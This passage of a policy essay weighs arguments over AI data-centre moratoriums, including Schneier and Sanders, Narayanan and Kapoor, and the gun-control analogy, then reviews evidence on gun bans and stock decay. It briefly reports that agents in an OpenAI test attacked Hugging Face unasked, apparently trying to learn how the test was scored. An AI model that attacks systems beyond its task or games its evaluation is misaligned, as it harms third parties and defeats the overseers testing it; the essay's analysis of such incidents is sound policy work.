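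Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but think the fund would undermine them. A government that owned half of these companies would gain whenever their value rose, so it would be tempted to relax rules and promote AI where it isn't wanted. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies and, in their view, has made the government slower to act on climate change. They would instead pursue the two aims separately, using taxes to share the wealth and public AI to influence the technology.

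Taxes don't remove the problem entirely. A treasury that relied on a compute tax would also lose money if AI companies shrank, although it would have no seats on their boards. The senator's plans conflict with each other in the same way, since a fund that owned half of OpenAI's stock would probably lose money during his moratorium.

These plans change who controls the computing, but none converts the buildings to another use. Most of an AI data centre's value is in its chips, cooling and power connection, so its most likely alternative use is another kind of computing. However, some AI chips are poorly suited to scientific simulations that need very precise arithmetic.

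The federal moratorium would also hinder public AI, because nobody could build a larger version of Alps in the United States until the moratorium ended. A government could still take over or reserve capacity in existing data centres.

### Buildings and concentrated power

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) accept most local complaints about data centres but worry that the buildings distract people from the power of the companies that own them. Those companies want the value that whole industries now create, from software to law and medicine. American companies are spending three quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres this year, which is only about half the size of the market for business software. On this view, a company can tolerate losing a fair number of planning disputes, and might even prefer them to arguments about how schools and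 hospitals use its products.

The writers also doubt how much the campaigns achieve. Opponents mostly defeat early, speculative proposals, while well-funded projects go ahead, as in Saline Township. Demand for large data centres could also fall as smaller models run on people's own phones and computers, much as demand fell short of the capacity of the fibre-optic cables laid around 2000.

Spending rose 84% in a year, so there is little sign yet of falling demand. If demand did fall, minimum-payment tariffs would matter more than a moratorium. The claim about distraction has looked weaker since the elections. In Pennsylvania, a former state environment secretary told WPSU that several state senate seats changed hands because of data centres. Anger about data centres seems to have brought the conduct of AI companies into politics, which is what Schneier and Sanders wanted.

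Their argument about the remedy is stronger, since a construction halt tends to favour companies that already own data centres. Someone worried mainly about concentrated power has good reason to prefer taxes, public models and limits on political spending.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar preference by a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should prepare society to withstand harm from AI, an approach they call resilience. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models.

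They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such controls also create single points of failure. If many services depend on one of the few permitted models, a flaw in that model affects them all. And a government that has relied on secrecy has no other defence if the weights leak.

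A resilience approach spreads defences across many organisations. Hospitals and power companies would get help to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and firms that make DNA to order would screen customers' requests. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, give the example of automated programs that search software for flaws. Anyone could download these programs, which for years have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the software, and security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that some earlier shifts in the balance between attack and defence were painful, and that schools and small public agencies are at real risk now.

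According to the same essay, a restriction is more drastic, and needs stronger reasons, if it guards against harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. A federal moratorium based on fear of superintelligence would meet the first two conditions but not the third, because Congress would have passed it. One based on electricity prices in PJM would be much less drastic, since customers are already paying them. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, says the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms, including environmental ones.

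The case against nonproliferation applies only partly to a building freeze. One argument is that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Another is that limits on access delay others by a few months at most. The first is too strong while leading models still depend on large, detectable groups of chips. The second is about how soon others copy the best models, but a freeze would delay the best models themselves, so the copies would also come later.

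A more basic disagreement is about control. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that organisations will try out AI systems in low-stakes settings before trusting them with more, and that faulty systems will fail these trials. In the Hugging Face attack, the trial itself caused the harm. This is evidence that testing needs its own rules, though one case doesn't refute the prediction. The paper acknowledges that some of the policies it favours, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if its view of the technology is wrong.

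Kapoor and Narayanan also give a reason to doubt that resilience will arrive quickly. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at providing these. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support.

### Whether a pause would bring rules sooner

That failure is the best evidence for the supporters' reply that legislators don't pass rules while building continues. A company free to build loses nothing while they argue, and each month it adds capacity that later rules may exempt. A halt costs it money every month, which gives it a reason to accept rules it would otherwise fight.

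Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that a pause can give a community time to negotiate, but achieves little unless officials use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more and bring residents into the decision. Otherwise the same conflict returns when the pause ends. New York's order does fairly well by this standard because it gives regulators specific work to do. The federal bill would collect data through its quarterly reports, but it wouldn't require anyone to negotiate or write anything during the pause. Brookings also says that moratoriums won't slow projects already under way. The federal bill, however, would slow them.

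Pennsylvania offers some support for the idea of leverage. Its House passed several data-centre bills, but all stalled in the Senate. Developers made binding commitments only after the governor could delay their permits. He did not need to stop everyone, because developers who agreed to the terms could proceed, which gave each one its own reason to sign. Under a general halt, a company that behaves well has to wait along with the rest. One of the stalled bills would let municipalities pause applications themselves, and it may advance when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

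BAAJA counts against the strong form of the supporters' reply, since Congress passed a cost rule while construction continued. Public anger clearly helped, and the Senate voted 16 days after an election in which data centres were a major issue. But the bill dated from September and offered developers faster permits. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) quotes opponents who say the AI industry wanted it passed before the new Democratic majority took office. Many Democrats who voted no also thought they would get better terms by waiting until January. Senator Angus King of Maine, who voted yes, called it "the bill that we can get right now".

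The supporters' reply is more persuasive about AI models, where Congress has passed no comparable rule. Even so, the federal bill would put pressure on the wrong companies. The largest AI companies could keep selling access to their existing data centres, while builders, chip companies and newer AI firms lost business. Those groups would lobby hard, but repeal would suit them better than meeting the halt's conditions. And no company could meet some of the conditions, such as preventing job losses across the economy.

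A halt would give legislators more leverage if it ended for each company that accepted specific obligations, such as independent testing of its models. BAAJA may have made such a bargain harder, because developers already have the faster permits that Congress might have offered in exchange.

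## How the gun-control analogy is used on each side

The argument for governing how people use AI, rather than its supply, resembles a familiar argument about guns. Some opponents of AI restrictions make the comparison explicitly, and a few supporters respond in the same terms. They are mostly discussing models or AI in general, and hardly any mention data centres, so an argument that works for AI may not apply to a halt in construction.

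### What an argument from analogy has to show

Someone who argues from analogy takes two things that share a feature and concludes that something else true of the first is also true of the second. This works only if the shared feature is the reason the conclusion holds for the first. For example, sharks and whales both have fins and live in the sea. Sharks swim with their fins, so it follows that whales can swim too, but not that whales breathe through gills as sharks do.

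Guns and AI are both common, useful to their owners and dangerous in the wrong hands. The same is true of cars and kitchen knives, which governments regulate very differently, so these similarities are little help in deciding how to regulate AI. To apply an argument about guns to AI, someone has to explain which feature of guns makes the argument work and show that AI shares it. Published models, chips and data centres may differ in whether they do. The argument also has to be right about guns, which is a matter of evidence.

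### Too many exist already

People often say that the United States has so many guns that ending sales would achieve little. *I Asked AI About Guns*, from the website of the American gun broadcaster Gun Talk, applies the same reasoning to AI. It says that AI, like guns, "is here, it exists", and that nobody can undo this.

The argument assumes that what already exists will last a long time, that it is enough to cause the harm people fear, and that new items would add little to the danger. These assumptions are plausible for guns, since a well-kept gun works for decades and a new pistol is not much deadlier than an old one. They also hold for some uses of published models. Copies last indefinitely, and GLM-5.3 can already turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack, an ability that a construction freeze would not remove.

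The argument that existing stock makes a halt futile fails for superintelligence, the danger that worries Sanders most, because nobody owns one yet. Chips also last only a few years, and each generation of models can do things the previous one could not. A closer analogy would be guns that became several times more powerful every year and needed new factories each time. Stopping the factories would matter a great deal, even if everyone kept their old guns.

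Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, written for gun owners, makes a more careful version of the argument, about future AI. It criticises ControlAI's plans to ban superintelligence and its precursors, such as automated AI research, and to license advanced developers. The article accepts that such rules might work for a short time, because data centres are big and use a lot of power, so hiding one would be about as hard as hiding a large illegal gun factory. But people can now print guns at home, which the article takes as proof that controlling the big manufacturers cannot contain a technology forever. As computing gets cheaper, it argues, someone will eventually be able to do advanced AI research in "mom's basement".

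Here the analogy is that production of both guns and AI moves from factories into homes. This has happened with guns but not with leading AI models, which still need large clusters of chips, though perhaps only for a few more years if algorithms keep improving quickly. The argument is therefore about how long controls would last, and according to the article, the question is how much time people have to prepare. A supporter of a temporary halt could agree with nearly all of this.

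The article also lists measures its writer would accept:

- banning AI from controlling critical infrastructure such as dams, power plants and pipelines
- limiting the resources an AI program can use
- keeping AI away from dangerous chemicals, explosives and weapons in most situations
- preparing better for misuse, including by hackers and people who build killer robots at home.

Most of these are rules about use or preparations for harm. The limit on resources is different because enforcing it would require measuring how much compute each program had and stopping it from getting more. That would probably need inspections or permits much like the licensing system the article rejects.

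One reader objected that the technology is already more widely available than guns ever were, because developers can rent chips from a cloud company by the second, from anywhere with an internet connection. Access is that easy, but the rented chips stay in the cloud company's building. The company can check who is renting them and cut off access, which nobody can do with a printed gun.

### The user is to blame

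Gun owners have long argued that people, not guns, kill people, so the law should punish criminals and leave the tool alone. Some people make the same argument about AI without mentioning guns. NH Journal reports that Sarah Scott of the free-market group Americans for Prosperity wants a New Hampshire law to stop anyone from saying that an AI tool is too powerful for people to have. The Blaze's *The data center mob wants your property rights too* (2026) argues that courts should compensate people whom a data centre harms, and that regulators should not decide in advance who may build.

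One premise of the case against restriction is that the tool makes little difference to what a determined person can do. Fortune (2025) gives the usual reply, that the tool makes the act easier. Someone who wanted to fake a video of a school shooting with ordinary editing software would need skill, experience and an expensive program, but with generative AI they only need to write a sentence. People who favour gun control similarly argue that it is easier to kill with a gun than with a knife. A person can be entirely to blame for a crime that would not have happened if the tool had been harder to get, so blaming the person doesn't settle whether to restrict the tool.

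Another premise is that a tool does no harm until a person decides to use it harmfully. This is nearly always true of guns, but it isn't true of every AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps on its own). During the test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

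Blaming the user here would mean blaming OpenAI. But the gun slogan is about people who choose to do harm, and OpenAI did not choose to attack anyone. OpenAI was responsible because of what it had built and how poorly it had contained it. The nearest gun case is a pistol that fires when dropped, where people would question the design before the owner's character.

OpenAI was both the maker and the user, which makes blame fairly easy to assign. Suppose a hospital had used similar agents to check its network, and they had broken into a supplier's network. The hospital would be the user, but it would have asked for nothing illegal and might have had no way of predicting the attack. Punishing it might make other hospitals wary of using agents, but would do much less to make the agents safe, because the hospital didn't train them and punishment doesn't deter software. The company that trained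 them would be in a far better position to prevent another attack.

So the slogan fails for harm that no person chose, though it still has some force for deliberate misuse. This supports rules for AI developers, such as safer testing, better containment and liability for what their agents do. It gives little support to a construction freeze, because OpenAI ran the agents on existing computers and a freeze that began the day before would not have stopped them.

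### Only law-breakers and rivals will keep theirs

In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a 2023 article for the conservative website American Thinker, Dean argues that banning guns for law-abiding people leaves criminals armed and produces "a society of plunder". He thinks AI regulation rests on the same faulty reasoning. Gun Talk instead says other countries will win the race if the United States regulates AI.

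The police may be able to help when a criminal breaks a country's laws, but another country isn't subject to those laws and has to be persuaded or pressed to accept limits.

The argument that gun bans disarm only law-abiding people works only against a ban that takes something away from those who obey it and that others can easily evade. A moratorium on building data centres meets neither condition, because hospitals and hackers would both keep the models they already have, and nobody can secretly build a 200 MW data centre. The argument fits a ban on possessing open-weight models much better, since honest companies would delete their copies and criminals would keep theirs. It also has some force against limits on chips, because smugglers have already moved many H100s.

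The argument about other countries is that an American freeze would amount to unilateral disarmament. This objection is much stronger against a long freeze than a short one. Comparing AI with guns adds little to the objection and obscures a possible solution, because governments can sign agreements and inspect one another's data centres, while a homeowner can't reach an agreement with every burglar.

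### Wide ownership as the best defence

Dean's main argument is that AI is safer when more people have it. He first rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He thinks nuclear safety depends on keeping the weapons in a few rational hands, because a nuclear exchange would destroy both sides. Guns are different, he argues, because the best answer to a mass shooter is another person with a gun, so spreading guns widely protects people from both criminals and the state.

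Dean argues that intelligence works like guns, in that a large difference in mental ability lets one person exploit another. In his view, this is why the law protects children and people with severe mental illness, and why the American constitution gives defendants a right to a lawyer, whose knowledge makes up for what they lack. A second AI could do the same for someone facing a more powerful one. Dean therefore wants governments to avoid regulation, and nonprofits to put more money into open models such as Llama 2 and StableLM.

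AI could be unlike a nuclear weapon without being like a gun. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, also objects to comparisons with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, calling them "a misleadingly simple analogy". But it prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, which would give little support to making the technology available to everyone.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a much more prominent version of the defence argument, without the gun analogy, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on 28 July. A longer letter from Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, followed in August. It says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. The letter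 makes the same argument about computer security, saying that widely available AI would help people to strengthen every system.

Dean and Zuckerberg have different balances of power in mind. Dean fears that regulation would leave AI to a few large companies, and he wants the public's AI to stay nearly as capable as theirs. Meta's letter describes a balance in which the police and the military keep "more weapons" than private citizens, and defenders have more compute and sometimes better models. People would then be safe partly because the authorities stay ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Dean's warning that guns held only by the state lead to tyranny.

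*AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, argues that the constitutional right to bear arms suits dangerous technology better than the right to free speech, because it endorses spreading such technology widely. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, makes a milder point about power. It hopes that language models will turn out "less like tanks and more like muskets", since more developers can now build such models and smaller versions run on people's own machines. Ordinary people could own muskets, while only governments and a few others can run tanks. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, which gives that hope some support.

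The most direct reply is *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe, 2026), which David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, wrote three days after Zuckerberg's newspaper article. Open Forum also published it as *Balance of terror*. Americans who support gun rights say that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Wroe asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones win.

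He doubts that so many people would reach a stable balance, since Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how to keep the peace between two main players. Even if a balance emerged, a long period of destructive cyberattacks might come first. Users can also strip the safeguards from any model they can download. He points out that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his own strategy, which suggests that the strategy may not be reliable for other serious dangers either.

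Wroe also rejects the choice between giving everyone unrestricted AI and letting a government and one or two companies control it. Elected governments can regulate AI without keeping it for themselves. This is a good answer to Dean, who treats regulation as centralisation, though rules that only large companies can afford to follow would still favour those companies.

Wroe is less convincing about guns themselves, because he says that statistics on gun deaths refute the "good guy" argument but gives no figures. His case against spreading AI, however, depends on whether one person's AI can stop another's, not on gun statistics.

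In a lawsuit, one side's AI can often counter the other's, since a better argument can defeat a weaker one. In computer security, this works only partly. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. Zuckerberg points out in his letter that Hugging Face and other companies relied on open models to patch their systems after recent incidents, so the July attack offers some evidence for both sides. Against an engineered virus, another copy of the same model is little help unless people can also make vaccines and protective equipment in time.

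Zuckerberg's letter partly answers the worry about a dangerous transition by proposing that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. He thinks this would not meaningfully delay public access. But the plan protects people only if those systems are repaired before attackers get the same model, and for a very capable model the repairs could take months. Delaying release long enough to finish them would be the kind of restriction he opposes.

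Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, thinks the "good guy with an AI" camp may be right about hacking. If it is wrong, he expects billions of dollars in damage and then a ban on open-weight models, long before the internet could collapse. That makes the outcome Wroe fears look less catastrophic. But thousands of people would already have downloaded the existing models, so the ban would only stop later releases.

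Lawfare notes that Meta also compares open models to open-source software. Open-source programs are often secure because many people can read the code and fix its mistakes. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so this advantage carries over only weakly. Wroe adds that security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse, not accidental flaws.

None of this clearly supports building more large data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do much of the building, and letting them add chips does not spread ownership, although it does help Meta offer free AI to billions of people. A freeze would not spread ownership either, since it would favour whoever already has a data centre. Someone persuaded by Dean might reasonably dislike both expansion and a freeze, and prefer open models and cheap chips for home computers.

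### Gun arguments for restriction

Supporters of AI limits seem to bring up guns less often than their opponents do. For example, Shooting News Weekly, not ControlAI itself, described ControlAI's plans as gun-control reasoning. Still, several gun policies have counterparts in the AI debate.

One approach is to regulate makers and sellers. A country may have millions of gun owners but far fewer manufacturers and shops, so it is easier to check buyers at the point of sale than to watch every owner. This approach suits AI chips even better than guns, because very few companies can make advanced chips. The American rule of January 2026 that makes chipmakers check their customers' identities is a kind of background check. The approach doesn't suit published models, which people can copy from one another without buying anything.

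The analogy fits licensing less closely, because a gun licence mostly concerns whether the owner is fit to have a dangerous but predictable object. ControlAI wants developers to show, before running an AI system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. That is closer to how governments approve medicines, because the main uncertainty is about the product. The best objection to licensing is Dean's warning that it would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire, makes the same point in NH Journal, saying that barriers to entry give existing companies a monopoly.

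In a buyback, the government pays owners to hand in what they have. This could work for chips but not for model weights, because anyone could sell a copy and keep another. At $40,000 each, a million H100s would cost $40 billion, or between 5 and 6% of what the four largest American data-centre builders plan to spend on capital projects this year. But sellers could spend the money on newer and faster chips, so a buyback would reduce total compute only if the government also limited new sales.

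Neither the Sanders bill nor New York's order includes a buyback. The closest gun policy to either would be a freeze on new sales that let owners keep the guns they have. The Sanders bill would also ban upgrades, which is comparable to a ban on improving those guns.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The comparison with the right to bear arms comes up most often in discussions of laws that protect the use of computers. The first such law was the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), sponsored by state senator Daniel Zolnikov. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

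The Act covers almost anything that helps people to compute, including hardware, software, algorithms and networks. If a state or local government restricts people's ability to own or use these things for lawful purposes, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act gives four examples of such an interest:

- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk-management policy
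- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially children, from harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending nuisances that data centres cause.

An earlier version would have required AI-controlled infrastructure to have a way of shutting down. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with the risk-management policy, which the operator does not have to write until it has started using the AI.

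A Montana town that paused data-centre construction would probably have to meet the Act's test, because the Act names cities, towns and counties and covers permits and ordinances. The nuisance example would help a town worried about noise, but it would help less if the town's reason was electricity prices, and hardly at all if it was superintelligence. The Act doesn't state that stopping a new building restricts the use of computers, so a developer would still have to persuade a court that it does.

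The Act is also weaker than a constitutional right because the legislature can amend or repeal it like any other statute. It therefore mainly affects local governments and state agencies. By its own terms, it does not override federal law, so a federal moratorium would still apply in Montana.

The Act rests on the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution and does not mention arms. The comparison comes from *Montana Just Gave Gun Owners a Digital Second Amendment* (2025), an article on the gun-rights website AmmoLand. The article focuses mainly on 3D-printed guns and expresses hope that the Act will stop Montana from banning design files or requiring printer software that blocks gun parts.

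The gun and computing laws are somewhat similar. The Montana Legislature's *Right to bear arms protected* (2025) lets the state burden that right only to further a compelling interest, and only by the least restrictive means. Zolnikov and many other lawmakers introduced the Montana Legislature's *Gun Owners Access to Justice Act* (2023), which proposed a compelling-interest test for gun restrictions. But American courts apply similar tests to free speech and other basic rights, so the similarity is poor evidence that he had guns in mind when he wrote the computing law.

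A proposed amendment to New Hampshire's constitution, sponsored by Ammon, came closer to an explicit comparison. It said that the right to use computation "shall not be infringed", the last four words of the Second Amendment, as NH Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025) records. But when Ammon explained his thinking at a panel discussion that NH Journal covered, he talked about freedom of the press and how the king once required people to register printing presses. A member of the public, the data scientist McCalmont, made the gun comparison. McCalmont's letter to the committee considering the amendment, *CACR6 (Right to Compute)*, said that a government monopoly on AI would be like a world in which only the government had firearms. The amendment died in a state House vote in January 2026, according to Citizens Count's *CACR 6 (2025)* (2025).

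Sponsors may have practical reasons to prefer comparing AI to the printing press. Comparing it to arms means conceding that it is dangerous, as Open Source Defense openly does, and governments already license and restrict many dangerous weapons. Critics of these laws don't seem to have used this point much.

### Few comparisons concern data centres

Hardly anyone applies the gun analogy to data centres specifically. Shooting News Weekly comes closest when it compares a hidden data centre to an illegal gun factory, but it is discussing a ban on superintelligence. Most people who compare AI with guns are commentators, many of them writing for gun owners, rather than the legislators or companies fighting over construction.

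Writers on data centres tend to choose other comparisons. The Blaze treats the dispute as a property matter and says that opponents who don't want a data centre on a piece of land should buy it themselves. The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* likens opponents of data centres to the activists who fought the Seabrook nuclear power plant in New Hampshire in the 1970s. An essay from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses earlier resistance to railways and power lines.

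These comparisons suit the local complaints better. Most gun arguments are about misuse and whether to blame the owner or the weapon. But a data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills, use scarce water or keep people awake even when it operates legally and as its owner intended.

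## What the record of gun laws shows, and where the likeness fails

The evidence on how gun bans affect crime is weaker than people who compare AI with guns tend to assume. Some take it for granted that bans fail because too many guns already exist, and others that bans save lives. The evidence is quite informative, however, about what happens when a law stops new supply and leaves the existing stock alone.

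Three laws make a useful comparison. In 1986 the United States barred private buyers from getting newly made machine guns but let owners keep those already registered. From 1994 to 2004 it banned new assault weapons and exempted existing ones. In 1996 Australia banned several types of gun, including those already in private hands, and made owners sell them to the government.

### The closed register for machine guns

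Since 1934, Americans have needed federal permission to own a machine gun, which keeps firing for as long as the user holds down the trigger. A 1986 law closed the federal register to new machine guns for private owners, so a private buyer can now legally get only a gun registered before the cut-off. This supply can't grow, and it slowly shrinks as guns break.

The register as a whole has still grown. ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024), a statistical report from the federal firearms agency, counts 782,958 registered machine guns in May 2024. That is 23% more than the 638,260 registered in February 2018. The total includes guns held by police forces, government agencies and licensed businesses, which can still add new ones, so the growth doesn't mean that the freeze failed. The District of Columbia has 26,469 registered machine guns but only 24 licensed gun businesses and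 collectors, so government agencies probably hold most of them. A data-centre moratorium that, unlike the Sanders bill, exempted the military or public laboratories could produce the same pattern.

Collectors pay far more for a registered machine gun than for a semi-automatic version of the same rifle because the private supply of machine guns is fixed. The freeze made existing owners' guns more valuable, much as a building freeze could raise rents at existing data centres.

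The freeze's effect on crime is hard to determine. Machine-gun owners had already needed permission for half a century, so if registered guns are rarely used in crimes, the older system may be the main reason. Criminals can also convert an ordinary pistol into a machine gun by adding a small part called a switch. *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches and Silencers*, published by The Smoking Gun, a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, describes a rise in switches, although federal law treats the switch itself as a machine gun. A freeze on new machine guns can't stop people from modifying the pistols they have, just as a freeze on data-centre construction can't stop AI companies from improving their software.

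### The assault-weapons ban of 1994

The 1994 law dealt with semi-automatic guns, which fire one round for each pull of the trigger. It banned certain models by name, along with others that had two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock or a barrel threaded for a silencer. It also banned most magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Guns and magazines made before 13 September 1994 stayed legal.

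Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) wrote the most detailed evaluation, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, with funding from the Justice Department's research arm. They estimated that the ban exempted more than 1.5 million assault weapons and about 25 million large magazines. Importers legally brought in another 4.7 million pre-ban magazines between 1995 and 2000.

Manufacturers and dealers reacted before the ban began. While Congress debated the ban in 1994, speculation raised the prices of some assault weapons by 50% or more, and manufacturers made over twice as many as in an average year from 1989 to 1993. The extra guns then helped bring prices nearly back to their old level by early 1996. Annual average prices moved less. Assault rifles cost almost a third more in 1995 than in 1993 before returning to their earlier price, while the inflation-adjusted price of assault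 pistols barely changed.

A long debate over a moratorium gives AI companies a similar reason to hurry. A law that exempted every project under way would reward the companies that broke ground first. The Sanders bill would remove most of that reward by also stopping half-built sites, but companies could still rush to fill finished buildings with chips.

Manufacturers also changed their designs, because removing the listed features made a gun legal even though it worked the same way. The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for stricter gun laws, estimated that the industry made more than a million slightly altered assault weapons during the ban. Any size threshold for data centres, such as New York's 50 MW, gives developers the same incentive to design around it.

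Koper and his co-authors used police records to track which guns were used in crime. In the six cities they examined, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%, but these weapons had figured in only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, and 8% at most. Large magazines mattered more because they were on 14 to 26% of the guns used in crime. In the four places with data, use of these magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, probably because so many exempted ones remained. The researchers therefore could not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence. They expected its effects to be small even if Congress renewed it, but warned that the exemptions would delay those effects and that it was too early for a final verdict.

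Later research has concentrated on mass shootings, in which assault weapons are more common. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *Public Mass Shootings*, analysed attacks that killed at least four people between 1966 and 2022, fitting separate trends for before, during and after the ban and adjusting for the national homicide rate. The upward trend weakened substantially while the ban was in force. They estimate that the ban prevented five shootings in its ten years, according to *Renewing Assault Weapons Ban Could Have Prevented Mass Shootings*, a summary by the University of Connecticut's ARMS. Keeping it would have prevented another 38 between 2005 and 2022, according to Everytown's *Assault weapons ban could have prevented public mass shootings*.

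These numbers are fragile. Using data that ended three years earlier, the same researchers had estimated that the ban prevented 11 shootings, not five. A national trend with no comparison group also can't easily separate the ban's effect from everything else that changed in 1994 and 2004.

Comparing states avoids some of that problem, and two such studies found no benefit from assault-weapon bans. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) reported that most of the laws it examined, including these bans, did not seem to affect how often mass public shootings happen. It found permit requirements promising for reducing the number of shootings, and magazine bans for reducing the number of victims. *US States with poor social health outcomes and more firearms* also found fewer deaths in states that restricted handgun magazines, but no link between assault-weapon bans and casualties. Its researchers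 point out that people can easily carry guns across state lines, so a state ban may achieve less than a national one would. Towns that pause data centres have a similar problem when the developer moves to a neighbouring area.

### Australia's compulsory buyback

On 28 April 1996 a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people and wounded 23 at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned several types of gun, tightened licensing and required owners to sell the banned weapons to the government. The buyback and an amnesty took in about 640,000 guns.

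Gun deaths fell after Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement, but they had already been falling. Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the research for RAND, an American policy institute, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, and judged the evidence strongest for reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women.

Other researchers disagree, often after analysing much the same data. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, by the economists Lee and Suardi, tested for sudden changes in gun deaths without assuming when they happened. If the law had caused a large drop, a break should have appeared soon after 1996. They found no sign of a large effect on homicide or suicide. A gradual effect would be harder to detect this way.

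Gilmour and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide*, compared gun deaths with other deaths using national death rates from 1961 to 2015. They found no additional effect on gun suicides among women. Among men the trend moved upwards, which can mean a slower decline rather than more deaths. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), they suspected that more comprehensive changes to gun law in 1991 had done more than the 1996 agreement. Duenow and Connelly (2023), in *The effect of gun buy‐back law reform on homicides and suicides*, still described the buyback's effect on gun deaths in general as "largely unresolved".

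Mass shootings are the most famous part of the Australian record. Researchers counted 13 attacks with at least five deaths between 1979 and the agreement, and none from then until 2013. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* objects that six of the 13 could have been carried out with any type of gun, and that in five of the others the killer used a type that the law did not ban. It also counts four more mass shootings in Australia since those counts were published.

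At the old rate, roughly 13 more attacks would have followed by 2013. There were none, which is unlikely to be luck. But if only two of the earlier attacks depended on guns that the law banned, removing those guns can't explain most of the change. Stricter licensing or something unrelated to the law might have contributed.

Australia's buyback reduced the number of guns once, but people then bought more of the types that remained legal. Australia now has more guns than ever before and still has no national register, according to Campbell, Predavec and Grundy in *Australian gun control*. The same thing would probably happen within a year or two of an AI chip buyback, because companies replace and add chips much faster than people buy guns.

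### RAND's verdict on the research

In January, RAND (2026) announced the fifth and final scheduled edition of its decade-long review of gun-law studies. The edition covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND has become more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, but says many areas still lack rigorous research.

RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) found "limited evidence", the weakest of its positive ratings, that bans on large magazines may reduce mass shootings and the deaths they cause. RAND calls the evidence on assault-weapon bans and mass shootings inconclusive. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes that passage and uses these ratings to argue against bans. But "inconclusive" means that researchers can't tell whether a ban works, which is different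 from finding that it doesn't.

RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains why the effects of gun laws are hard to estimate. Researchers have only 50 states to compare, and homicides and mass shootings are rare enough to make small effects hard to detect. Research on suicide has weaknesses too. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* assessed six systematic reviews of limits on access to guns and rated the quality of five as critically low.

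People who say gun bans plainly work and people who say they plainly don't both overstate the evidence. Even a clear answer would have little bearing on AI, since chips and pistols cause harm so differently. The evidence on supply is more relevant. The 1994 ban exempted a large, durable stock, which delayed its effects, and the debate before the ban had enlarged that stock.

### How quickly a frozen stock shrinks

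How much an exemption matters depends on how long the exempted things last. If a fraction r of those remaining disappears each year and none are replaced, the share left after t years is (1 − r)^t. Half are left after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − r) years.

| Share lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 34 years |
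| 7.5% | 68% | 46% | 9 years |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 4 years |

Annual losses of 1% for guns and 15% for AI chips are plausible illustrations, not measurements. But even if guns disappeared twice as fast and chips half as fast, half the chips would be gone about 25 years before half the guns.

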